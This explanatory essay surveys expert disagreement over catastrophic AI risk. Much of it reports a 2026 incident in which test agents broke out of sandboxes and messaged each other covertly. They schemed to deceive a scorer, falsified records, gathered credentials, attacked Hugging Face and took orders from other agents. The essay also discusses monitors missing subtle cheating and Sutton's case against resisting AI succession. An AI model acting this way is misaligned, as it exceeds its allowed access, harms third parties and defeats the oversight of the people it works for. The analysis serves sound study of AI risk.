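Ng helped start Google Brain, one of Google's deep learning groups, and the online education company Coursera. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century.

Hinton's 10 percent is a million times higher than Ng's figure and covers only a decade. Ng's figure implies an expected loss of 800 lives over a hundred years, and at that level hardly any costly precaution would pass the test in Bengio's argument, so differences in caution alone can't explain their disagreement.

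Ng's figure is also hard to defend. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that Hinton is right about a 10 percent risk gives a risk of at least one in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's estimate. To go as low as Ng does, a person has to be almost certain that Hinton, Bengio and Russell are all mistaken. Nobody has the data to support that much confidence, and Ng doesn't need it to reject Hinton's estimate.

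He makes a better argument when he compares AI to airplanes as an engineering problem. At a conference in New Delhi on 22 October 2026, he said that people can't control airplanes perfectly but have made them much safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He regards the attack on Hugging Face as another problem of that kind, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). LeCun makes the same comparison, and Bengio's reply about irreversible failures applies to both men's arguments.

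Ng also said that nobody blames a hammer for a dent in the wall, and that companies would like to be able to say "my rogue AI did it". The analogy describes an AI agent poorly, because a hammer doesn't choose what to hit, but his conclusion about responsibility is sound. A company should answer for what its agents do, even if nobody told them to do it. Bengio's proposal for compulsory insurance depends on the same principle.

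Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet dataset, said in 2024 that the risk of human extinction was overhyped and "blown out of control", as quoted in Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*. Like Ng, she opposed California's AI safety bill that year. In August 2026 the Chinese news portal Sina reported that she had told Bloomberg Silicon Valley should examine its own part in making people afraid.

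In a podcast interview published in October by 凤凰网 as *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), Li said people should stop talking about AI replacing humans and think of it as augmenting them. She added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be. Hinton could share that hope, since it is compatible with thinking that things could go badly wrong. Li also has a commercial stake in the technology. In September the chip company AMD announced that it would buy her start-up, World Labs, for $8.2 billion, and it is making her its chief scientist.

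Schmidhuber told the Guardian in May 2023 that nobody could stop the advance of AI and that most research aimed to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. Like supporters of open weights, he expects good actors to have the same tools as bad ones. He has long predicted that very intelligent machines will set their own goals, lose interest in people and spread into space, where most of the resources are. So he accepts much of what alarms Hinton but trusts that the machines will leave us alone. They might, but they would need energy and materials from Earth before leaving.

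Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, wants the discussion to stay closer to the evidence. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, from September 2026, she recalled that Altman had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although the model now seems quaint. She also objected that a handful of large companies would decide who slows down, and everyone else would have to accept it. That objection doesn't depend on whether the danger is real, and people who favor a slowdown need to answer it.

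### Sutton's case for letting machines succeed us

Sutton and Barto developed reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use to turn language models into agents. They agree that companies have been careless. According to Exame's *Vencedores do Prêmio Turing fazem alerta sobre IAs sem sistemas de segurança* (2025), when they received the Turing Award in March 2025, Barto said that engineers had developed practices to reduce the harmful effects of technology and that he didn't see AI companies following them. Ng could make the same complaint, since it is about ordinary engineering.

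Sutton's view of the long term is much more unusual. In September 2025 he gave Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, a four-step argument that digital minds or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now:

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
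4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

The fourth step is essentially Hinton's claim that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, and it has the same weakness, since power also depends on law and institutions. The first step explains why Sutton doesn't expect a treaty to prevent any of this.

Sutton and Hinton disagree about whether people should resist the rise of powerful AI. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton called AI the next big step in the development of the universe, to be greeted with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes another talk, in which he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that people should not resist their rise.

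The replacement of people by machines could be inevitable without being good. People can't avoid dying, but they still work hard to die later and less painfully. Sutton needs a separate moral argument that the machines' lives would be worth at least as much as the human lives they replaced. If the machines felt nothing, there would be nobody to benefit.

He may see less to lose than Hinton does. According to China Daily, he said at a conference in July 2026 that an AI system "dies" when it stops running and can be restarted when the power returns, and that people might one day have their minds rebuilt digitally after death. If that were possible, some people could take part in the succession, though this is pure speculation for now.

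Sutton agrees with LeCun that current methods are incomplete. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left his previous company in July to found Oak Lab, which aims to build a machine that keeps learning while it works and needs only about 20 watts. LeCun and Sutton, two of the most decorated skeptics about LLMs, are both trying to build what they think LLMs lack.

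### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other researchers object to the focus on catastrophic risk. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". When the call for a pause appeared in March 2023, they and their co-authors replied that it ignored harms already taking place. They wrote that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, and that AI was concentrating power in fewer hands. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible, because people and companies decide what to build and where to use it.

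Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. She doubts that a system could be brilliant enough to defeat humanity but fail to understand what people meant by an instruction. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine misreads a simple order, but it is less effective against Russell and Bengio, who worry that a system might understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else.

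Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a broader alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because inventions have to be turned into useful products and organizations then have to rearrange their work around them, which happens only as fast as people can adapt. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do only what its surroundings allow. In their view, people can therefore keep control through restricted access, monitoring and audits, without first solving the problem of the system's goals.

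The argument about slow adoption is probably the strongest version of the skeptical case, since it doesn't require AI to stay weak. It works well for hospitals and banks, but less well for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection.

Hinton answered the charge of distraction in May 2023, when he told CNN that the concerns of critics like Gebru were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. That sounded dismissive. He was more careful later that year, when he told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that being replaced by more intelligent machines was the greater threat. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, he began with present harms, including surveillance and online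 fraud, before turning to the loss of control.

In his answer, Hinton compares the size of the harms but says little about how likely they are. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, develops this objection using a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. He argues that extinction makes the exposure enormous, but that "AI" is too vague to assess as a hazard. Hinton would need to specify which systems, with what access, could do the damage.

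Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that worry about an AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about different dangers.

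Participants worried much more about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, enough to detect a fairly modest decline in that concern.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public said soon after reading a few headlines. Gebru and her colleagues are at least as worried about how governments, funders and researchers spend their limited time and money. A senator who worries about both bias and extinction may have time to draft a bill on only one of them.

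Some evidence from inside the field points the other way. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, describes an Atlantic article by Alex Reisner, who attended the leading AI research conference NeurIPS in San Diego. Reisner complained that Bengio talked about the future use of AI to sway public opinion without mentioning the fake videos that already do so. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said in a talk there that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and little else. These are two people's impressions of one event and much weaker evidence than an experiment, but they concern the people whose attention matters most to the objection.

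Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in a preprint that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners against extinction would benefit from talking more about present harms.

Lawmakers can address both kinds of risk. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists cyberattacks, disinformation and accidents alongside models that copy themselves or escape human control.

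### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Ng, who calls such warnings a distraction, also sees a financial motive for them. He said in New Delhi that frightening claims bring AI companies publicity, impress investors, and help persuade governments to restrict free models that compete with theirs. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing before the companies sell shares to the public. Benthall also noted that the alarm was coming ahead of these share sales.

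The physicist Michael Nielsen finds such explanations "too glib". Many people who fear AI have given up fortunes to work on safety, he writes, and the skeptics would surely rather stay alive than get rich. He thinks the two sides sincerely start from different assumptions. His own main fear is that very powerful AI would help somebody discover a cheap way to kill most of humanity. He also worries that skeptics who find a rogue machine implausible dismiss this danger too.

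The companies have made some sacrifices for their stated beliefs. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A company that cared only about publicity could have issued a warning and kept to its schedule. But six weeks is a short delay, and a general slowdown would also suit a company that was already ahead.

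Motives can't settle the matter, because rules that executives sincerely want may still shut out their competitors, and a self-interested warning may still be correct. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, X and Sharma (2026) accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may be serving themselves, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### Who changed their minds in 2026

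The clearest change came at Meta. While LeCun was its chief AI scientist, the company was the best-known home of skepticism about catastrophic risk. By July 2026, Meta AI's chief scientist was Shengjia Zhao, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and written that AI was progressing faster than society might be ready for. In his November warning, Alexandr Wang also said that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reported. Russell remarked that month that Meta had resisted the idea for a while and now agreed. But this is mostly a change of personnel, since different people now lead Meta's research and LeCun has not changed his view.

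Paul Christiano's alarm better shows how the evidence has affected an individual expert. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. In November 2026 lectures included in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said the odds would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The second estimate assumes that nobody takes special care, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but his sense of urgency has plainly grown. He now thinks that a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and that development should probably slow down immediately.

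Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. According to Wallstreetcn, in September he called current models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created, but he blamed the summer's escapes on weak containment and not on any tendency toward autonomy. He can therefore take the danger of misuse seriously without accepting Hinton's account of why agents would seek control.

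It is hard to name an eminent researcher who moved from alarm to dismissal during the year. Ng's wording has barely changed since 2023, although he credits OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously. Journalists are more likely to report a frightening change of mind than a reassuring one, so these cases are weak evidence about the whole profession. Surveys of ordinary researchers are a better guide.

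## What they really disagree about, and the evidence on each point

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun often seem to be arguing about a single number, the chance that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. Their estimates of it depend on three questions:

1. Can present methods lead to superintelligence, and how soon?
2. Do capable agents come to pursue aims that people did not give them?
3. Can developers build control into such systems?

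People who are uncertain about each question can still reach very different estimates of the overall risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 50 percent, the chance that it would pursue harmful aims at 50 percent, and the chance that built-in controls would then fail at 40 percent. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 10 percent. Someone who puts each chance at 10 percent gets 0.1 percent, a hundred times less. These numbers are invented, and they leave out misuse, which requires only a capable system and a malicious person.

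### What LeCun said LLMs could not do

LeCun has made specific claims about what LLMs could not learn, so his record is easier to check than most. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed that no text explained anything so obvious. Within about a year, ChatGPT could correctly answer what happens to the object. LeCun had underestimated how much a network can infer about the physical world from text written for other purposes.

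In March 2023 LeCun set a puzzle about seven gears in a ring, each meshing with its two neighbors. He asked which way gear 7 would turn if someone turned gear 3 clockwise. None of the gears can move, because neighboring gears have to turn in opposite directions, which is impossible around a ring with an odd number of gears. GPT-4 found the answer after a user added that LeCun had set the puzzle and doubted an AI could solve it. A person who understood gears wouldn't need that hint, so LeCun still had some reason to call the model's understanding shallow.

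LeCun's larger predictions have later deadlines. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central part of an AI system, which puts the deadline between 2028 and 2030. As he was leaving Meta, he told the Financial Times that LLMs were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

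LeCun sounded less absolute at VivaTech on 17 June 2026. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he called better language models one possible path, though "kind of a slow way". He also predicted that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". Amodei coined the phrase "country of geniuses" for millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel laureates. LeCun's prediction can be checked at the end of 2027.

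So far, the evidence has gone most against LeCun's narrowest claims. That should lower anyone's confidence in his broad claims, because he derived both from the view that a system can't learn enough about the world from text. The broad claims could still be true, since a system could pass many tests and still lack something that superintelligence requires.

### What the 2026 results measure

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are the most awkward for LeCun, because the test comes close to measuring what he says LLMs lack. A system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*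 (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's newest model on 3 September, 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

The lower figure is the fair one to compare with other models. LeCun could also reply by pointing to the gap between the two figures. He already says an LLM combined with search is no longer a pure LLM, and he could say the same of one that depends so heavily on the software around it.

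AI models improved just as fast at mathematics. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish the best models.

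The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if errors had made 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems unanswerable, a model that scored 5 percent overall would have solved only about 9 percent of the answerable ones.

LeCun no longer disputes this kind of progress. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 reports. Those are the fields where a computer can check the answers.

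METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses a measure that is closer to LeCun's worry that errors pile up. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

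These figures fit neatly into LeCun's own formula, in which the chance of getting through n steps without a fatal error is (1 − e)ⁿ. If each minute of work counts as a step, then

(1 − e)^3.5 = 0.5 gives e ≈ 18 percent for GPT-4, and

(1 − e)^720 = 0.5 gives e ≈ 0.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

On this reading, errors do accumulate, as LeCun said, but the error rate fell nearly 200-fold in three years. He had not expected that without a major redesign. The formula also helps to explain why people still find these systems unreliable. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would reach a 99 percent success rate only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The calculation is crude, because the risk of error in real tasks varies from minute to minute.

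In March 2026, METR corrected its values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 percent, which is small compared with a 200-fold change. More seriously, METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It has already given one model, Claude Mythos Preview, a value of "at least 16 hours", so the measure can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down. Most of the tasks also involve software, one of LeCun's two exceptions.

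### What still supports LeCun

Household robots remain far behind. When the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot called NEO in October 2025, it planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Earlier that year another company, Physical Intelligence, showed robots tidying unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, though they made many mistakes. Its engineers had started from a network already trained on text and images, so even this partial success depended partly on the methods LeCun criticizes. Both examples date from 2025, and robots are improving, but neither came close to what LeCun asked for in Seoul, a robot that can do things nobody has trained it to do.

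LLMs also still need far more data than people do. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, or about 5 × 10⁸ bytes of text. In 2024, LeCun put an LLM's training text at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, some 40,000 times as much. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a trained model can learn a new game from little experience, but not that the model itself can be trained on the amount of data a child gets.

LeCun has long said that LLMs can seem brilliant and then suddenly look stupid. The investigation of that summer's attack on Hugging Face produced a less obvious piece of evidence for this, because one model did both. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, had taken part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had too many records to read by hand, so they gave most of the work to agents running the same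 model. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators think that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

But LeCun's exceptions may cover most of what matters for safety, because an agent that can't load a dishwasher might still write software well enough to attack a hospital or speed up AI research.

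LeCun should change his mind if a system built around an LLM learns an unfamiliar household job from a few demonstrations, or produces a new scientific idea that experts adopt even though no computer could have verified it. Hinton and Bengio should expect a longer wait if time horizons level off for two years after METR writes longer tasks, while companies keep spending more, or if progress stays confined to work that a computer can check.

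Much of their argument would still hold if machines took longer to match people, since LeCun also expects them to do so eventually. Whether such machines would be dangerous depends on what they would try to do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could break into software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without permission to reach the internet or other agents. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it applies to public products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

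The makers of ExploitGym estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, nobody could get the flag by the permitted route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident.

Stuck agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry, reports that they found a way to calculate the flag for any task in only four hours. But some had read the paper that describes the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and they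 then set out to deceive the scorer.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found the flag, and any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

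OpenAI had several chances to stop this, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board, but the managers who dealt with a related security failure in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. A security alert finally led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

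### Whether the agents did as they were asked

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

He is largely right about the sandboxes. OpenAI had tested them, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. But every sandbox connected to the same shared service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI also did not run its program for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the program would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

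He is wrong that the agents did as OpenAI asked. OpenAI had instructed them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Many of them recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. A few refused, and one called what it saw "clearly unethical".

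Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defends a more careful version of LeCun's view. Its author defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and argues that these agents had none because they broke out only to serve a goal that OpenAI had given them. As far as anyone can tell, most of them were ultimately pursuing that goal. But Hinton and Bengio's argument does not require machines to invent their ultimate goals. They predict that an agent with an ordinary goal will adopt instrumental subgoals, such as gaining access and avoiding oversight. An agent that attacks a company to pass a test is an example of this.

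The records only partly fit their theory. Some agents collected passwords and access that no longer helped with their own tasks, because these might be useful to the group, which looks like a subgoal displacing the original goal. Others deliberately ended their own runs to find out something for the rest, which is the opposite of self-preservation. In his September post, Bengio suggested predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. But these agents spent days attacking a company because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and they often got in one another's way. The theory is therefore a rough guide to how such systems behave, though confused agents can still do real damage.

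The theory also does little to explain how readily the agents took orders from one another. One agent stopped because it judged that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. OpenAI lists four kinds of misalignment behind the incident: adopting other agents' goals, communicating without authorization, persisting at impossible tasks, and reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. The company concluded in its technical report that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

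Hinton told NDTV Profit that the agents' behavior was "a stark warning of what they can already do". The reports support that, as well as a limited version of his argument about subgoals, namely that agents under strong pressure to pass a test break rules they understand and seek access nobody gave them. The reports do not show that the agents wanted control for its own sake or would have hurt anyone to get it. LeCun's reading explains why the agents succeeded, but it does not explain why they tried to get that access in the first place.

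### Whether training teaches agents to hide

Bengio fears that developers' responses to such incidents will make the next ones harder to detect. Wallstreetcn quotes him warning that companies may only be covering up misalignment by rewarding and selecting AI systems that cheat without getting caught.

Suppose a model has 100 tricks for cheating, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle. A monitor catches 90 percent of the obvious tricks and 10 percent of the subtle ones, and training removes whatever the monitor catches. The first round catches 81 obvious tricks and 1 subtle one, which leaves 9 of each. The second round catches about 8 obvious tricks and 1 subtle one. The developers see detected tricks fall from 82 to 9, a ninefold improvement. But the total number of tricks at the start of each round fell only from 100 to 18, and half of those 18 were subtle ones that the monitor rarely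 catches.

The example assumes that punishing one trick has no effect on the others. The subtle tricks would disappear too if the model learned a general lesson about honesty, but they would multiply if it learned a general lesson about avoiding detection.

OpenAI found evidence for the first half of Bengio's account, that training can teach cheating. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behavior. The agents also sent each other more unauthorized messages.

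The evidence on hiding is more mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 7 percent of the agents whose records they examined had falsified part of those records, by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also didn't hide their reasoning, so OpenAI's monitor could have caught them. The investigators aren't sure why the agents left their reasoning visible, but they note that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. A company that began punishing models for what they write in their reasoning might lose this way of monitoring them.

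An experiment at Anthropic gives some grounds for hope. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including ones that reward cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks and in a replica of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. In other situations it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet.

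However, when the researchers told it that it would receive a grade for such things, it did them. That is a serious exception, because businesses also judge work by scores and targets, and an agent might treat many ordinary jobs as graded.

The official inquiries leave the most important questions open. OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. METR had said a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but its team had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates under review and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

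Later disclosures make a wider pattern more likely. NDTV Profit mentions six more cases at OpenAI, including some in which models concealed mistakes or sought unauthorized credentials. It also mentions a Google test in which Gemini agents entered the systems of three real companies.

LeCun should accept that he was wrong about agents if they behave this way in everyday use, rather than in a hacking test, on tasks they can solve honestly. Hinton and Bengio should worry less if developers reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and rule-breaking then falls and stays low as the models become more capable. The models would have to be unable to recognize the tests, which is getting difficult to ensure. Transformer noted that, according to the safety report Bengio chairs, models are increasingly aware when people are studying them.

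### Maternal instincts and hardwired objectives

Even if capable agents tend to develop unwanted aims, their makers might be able to prevent it. In August 2025 Hinton and LeCun exchanged proposals for doing so and came closer to agreement than they had in years.

Hinton spoke first, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He said that technology companies were wrong to expect people to stay dominant over submissive machines, because systems much more intelligent than people would find ways around any restriction. They could control us, he said, as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. He then returned to his one counterexample, the baby that controls its mother. Evolution has given mothers instincts that make it very hard to ignore a crying baby. He proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts" too, so that it would still care about people once it was more powerful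 than them. CNN quoted him as saying that an AI that didn't parent him would replace him.

Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. But he argued that once such systems existed, most of them would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was offering a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. He wanted developers to build what he called objective-driven AI, hardwired so that it could act only to complete objectives people had given it, within guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails, and added that a system would need many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared the guardrails to instincts in animals and people. He wrote that evolution gave many species a drive to look after their young, and that as a side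 effect they often care for other small and helpless creatures.

The two men agreed that intelligence alone would not make a machine kind, that safety had to come from the system's goals rather than from containment, and that people had to install the right drives before the system became powerful. LeCun bluntly dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, but his reply shows that he thinks somebody has to design safety into the system, and that he expects them to succeed.

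Hinton and LeCun disagreed about who would be in charge. Hinton compares AI to a mother and people to her baby, and a mother decides what is good for her baby even when it protests. LeCun wants machines that submit to people, and he told Manyika that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference as Hinton, also rejected his comparison and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton would presumably reply that he would also prefer people to be in charge, but doesn't believe that would last.

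LeCun compared future AI systems to doctoral students whose supervisor tells them what to work on. But in the same conversation, he said that researchers make breakthroughs only if managers give them "a very long leash" and get out of their way. If that also holds for AI, a laboratory that wants breakthroughs will supervise its systems less closely and have to rely more on the guardrails.

### What neither proposal solves

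LeCun's two main guardrails, obedience and empathy, can conflict. Suppose a man who has been drinking tells his household robot to bring him the car keys. The penalty is 10 points for disobeying him and 100 points for a crash. The robot predicts a 15 percent chance of a crash if it brings the keys, which makes the expected penalty for obeying 15 points, so it refuses. If its makers had set the penalty for disobedience at 20, it would have brought the keys. Somebody has to choose these numbers for every kind of conflict, and also decide whom the machine should obey when two people disagree. A perfectly obedient machine would also be useful to a dictator, and LeCun himself fears concentrated power.

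Specifying the guardrail is harder still. Engineers can measure the distance between a robot and a wall, but nobody has an equation for empathy. They would probably have to train a network to estimate how people feel and build its estimate into the system. The guardrail would be hardwired, but it would rely on a learned estimate with the same kind of hidden gaps that LeCun complains about in LLMs. A powerful planner might choose a plan that scored well only because the network had misjudged it.

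Maternal instincts in nature have gaps like this. A reed warbler will exhaust itself feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because a large open beak and loud begging are enough to trigger the instinct. Evolution also produced these instincts through many failures, and developers could not safely fail that often with a system that might escape their control.

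Hinton's argument that an AI with maternal instincts would want to keep them is plausible, because a system that judges changes to itself by its present aims will reject any change that threatens them. But a system with a faulty aim, such as making people look happy whether or not they are, would defend it just as firmly. LeCun wants guardrails that users cannot alter, but their makers would need to correct mistakes, and the system would have to let them. Both proposals therefore require developers to get the crucial drive right, and to know that they have, before the system is strong enough to resist correction, but neither man has explained how they could check.

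Current training methods give partial results at best. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents withdrew, and others refused to let the group deceive a real person by email. So training had given the models some restraint, but they often abandoned it under pressure from other agents. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), OpenAI said on 16 September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. LeCun can fairly say that LLMs are not his design, and that nobody has yet built a powerful system with the guardrails he describes. Bengio could say the same of Scientist AI, which separates prediction from goals.

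Researchers could test LeCun's claim that his design makes AI systems safe. They could put a planner of that design in a simulated home or factory, give it fixed guardrails, and pay outside teams to look for plans that obey the guardrails but hurt someone. They would then repeat the test with stronger planners. If the stronger planners found more loopholes, as Bengio's argument about goals and safety specifications implies they would, LeCun should stop making the claim. If they found fewer, because a better world model also represents what people mean more accurately, Hinton and Bengio should lower their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. LeCun said in June that his company's technology would not be ready next year, and Hinton has not yet offered a testable design.

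## How an outsider can weigh experts who disagree

Nobody has yet run the experiments that could show whether LeCun's guardrails or Hinton's maternal instincts would work, and governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone does. Most of the officials involved, and nearly all of the people who vote for them, can't check the technical arguments themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone in that position could reasonably trust one expert more than another. He suggested five kinds of evidence:

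- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, as shown by degrees and prizes, for example
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### The arguments they offer

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only a specialist can check it and exoteric if anyone can. Whether a network can learn physics from text is an esoteric question, but much of the dispute over catastrophe is exoteric. People don't need to understand backpropagation to ask whether competing companies will hold back a profitable product, or whether engineers could learn from an accident that nobody survived.

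For claims that outsiders can't check, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other's arguments. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more about the question. Goldman warns against judging by speed or polish, because practiced debaters and coached witnesses can have both without knowing much.

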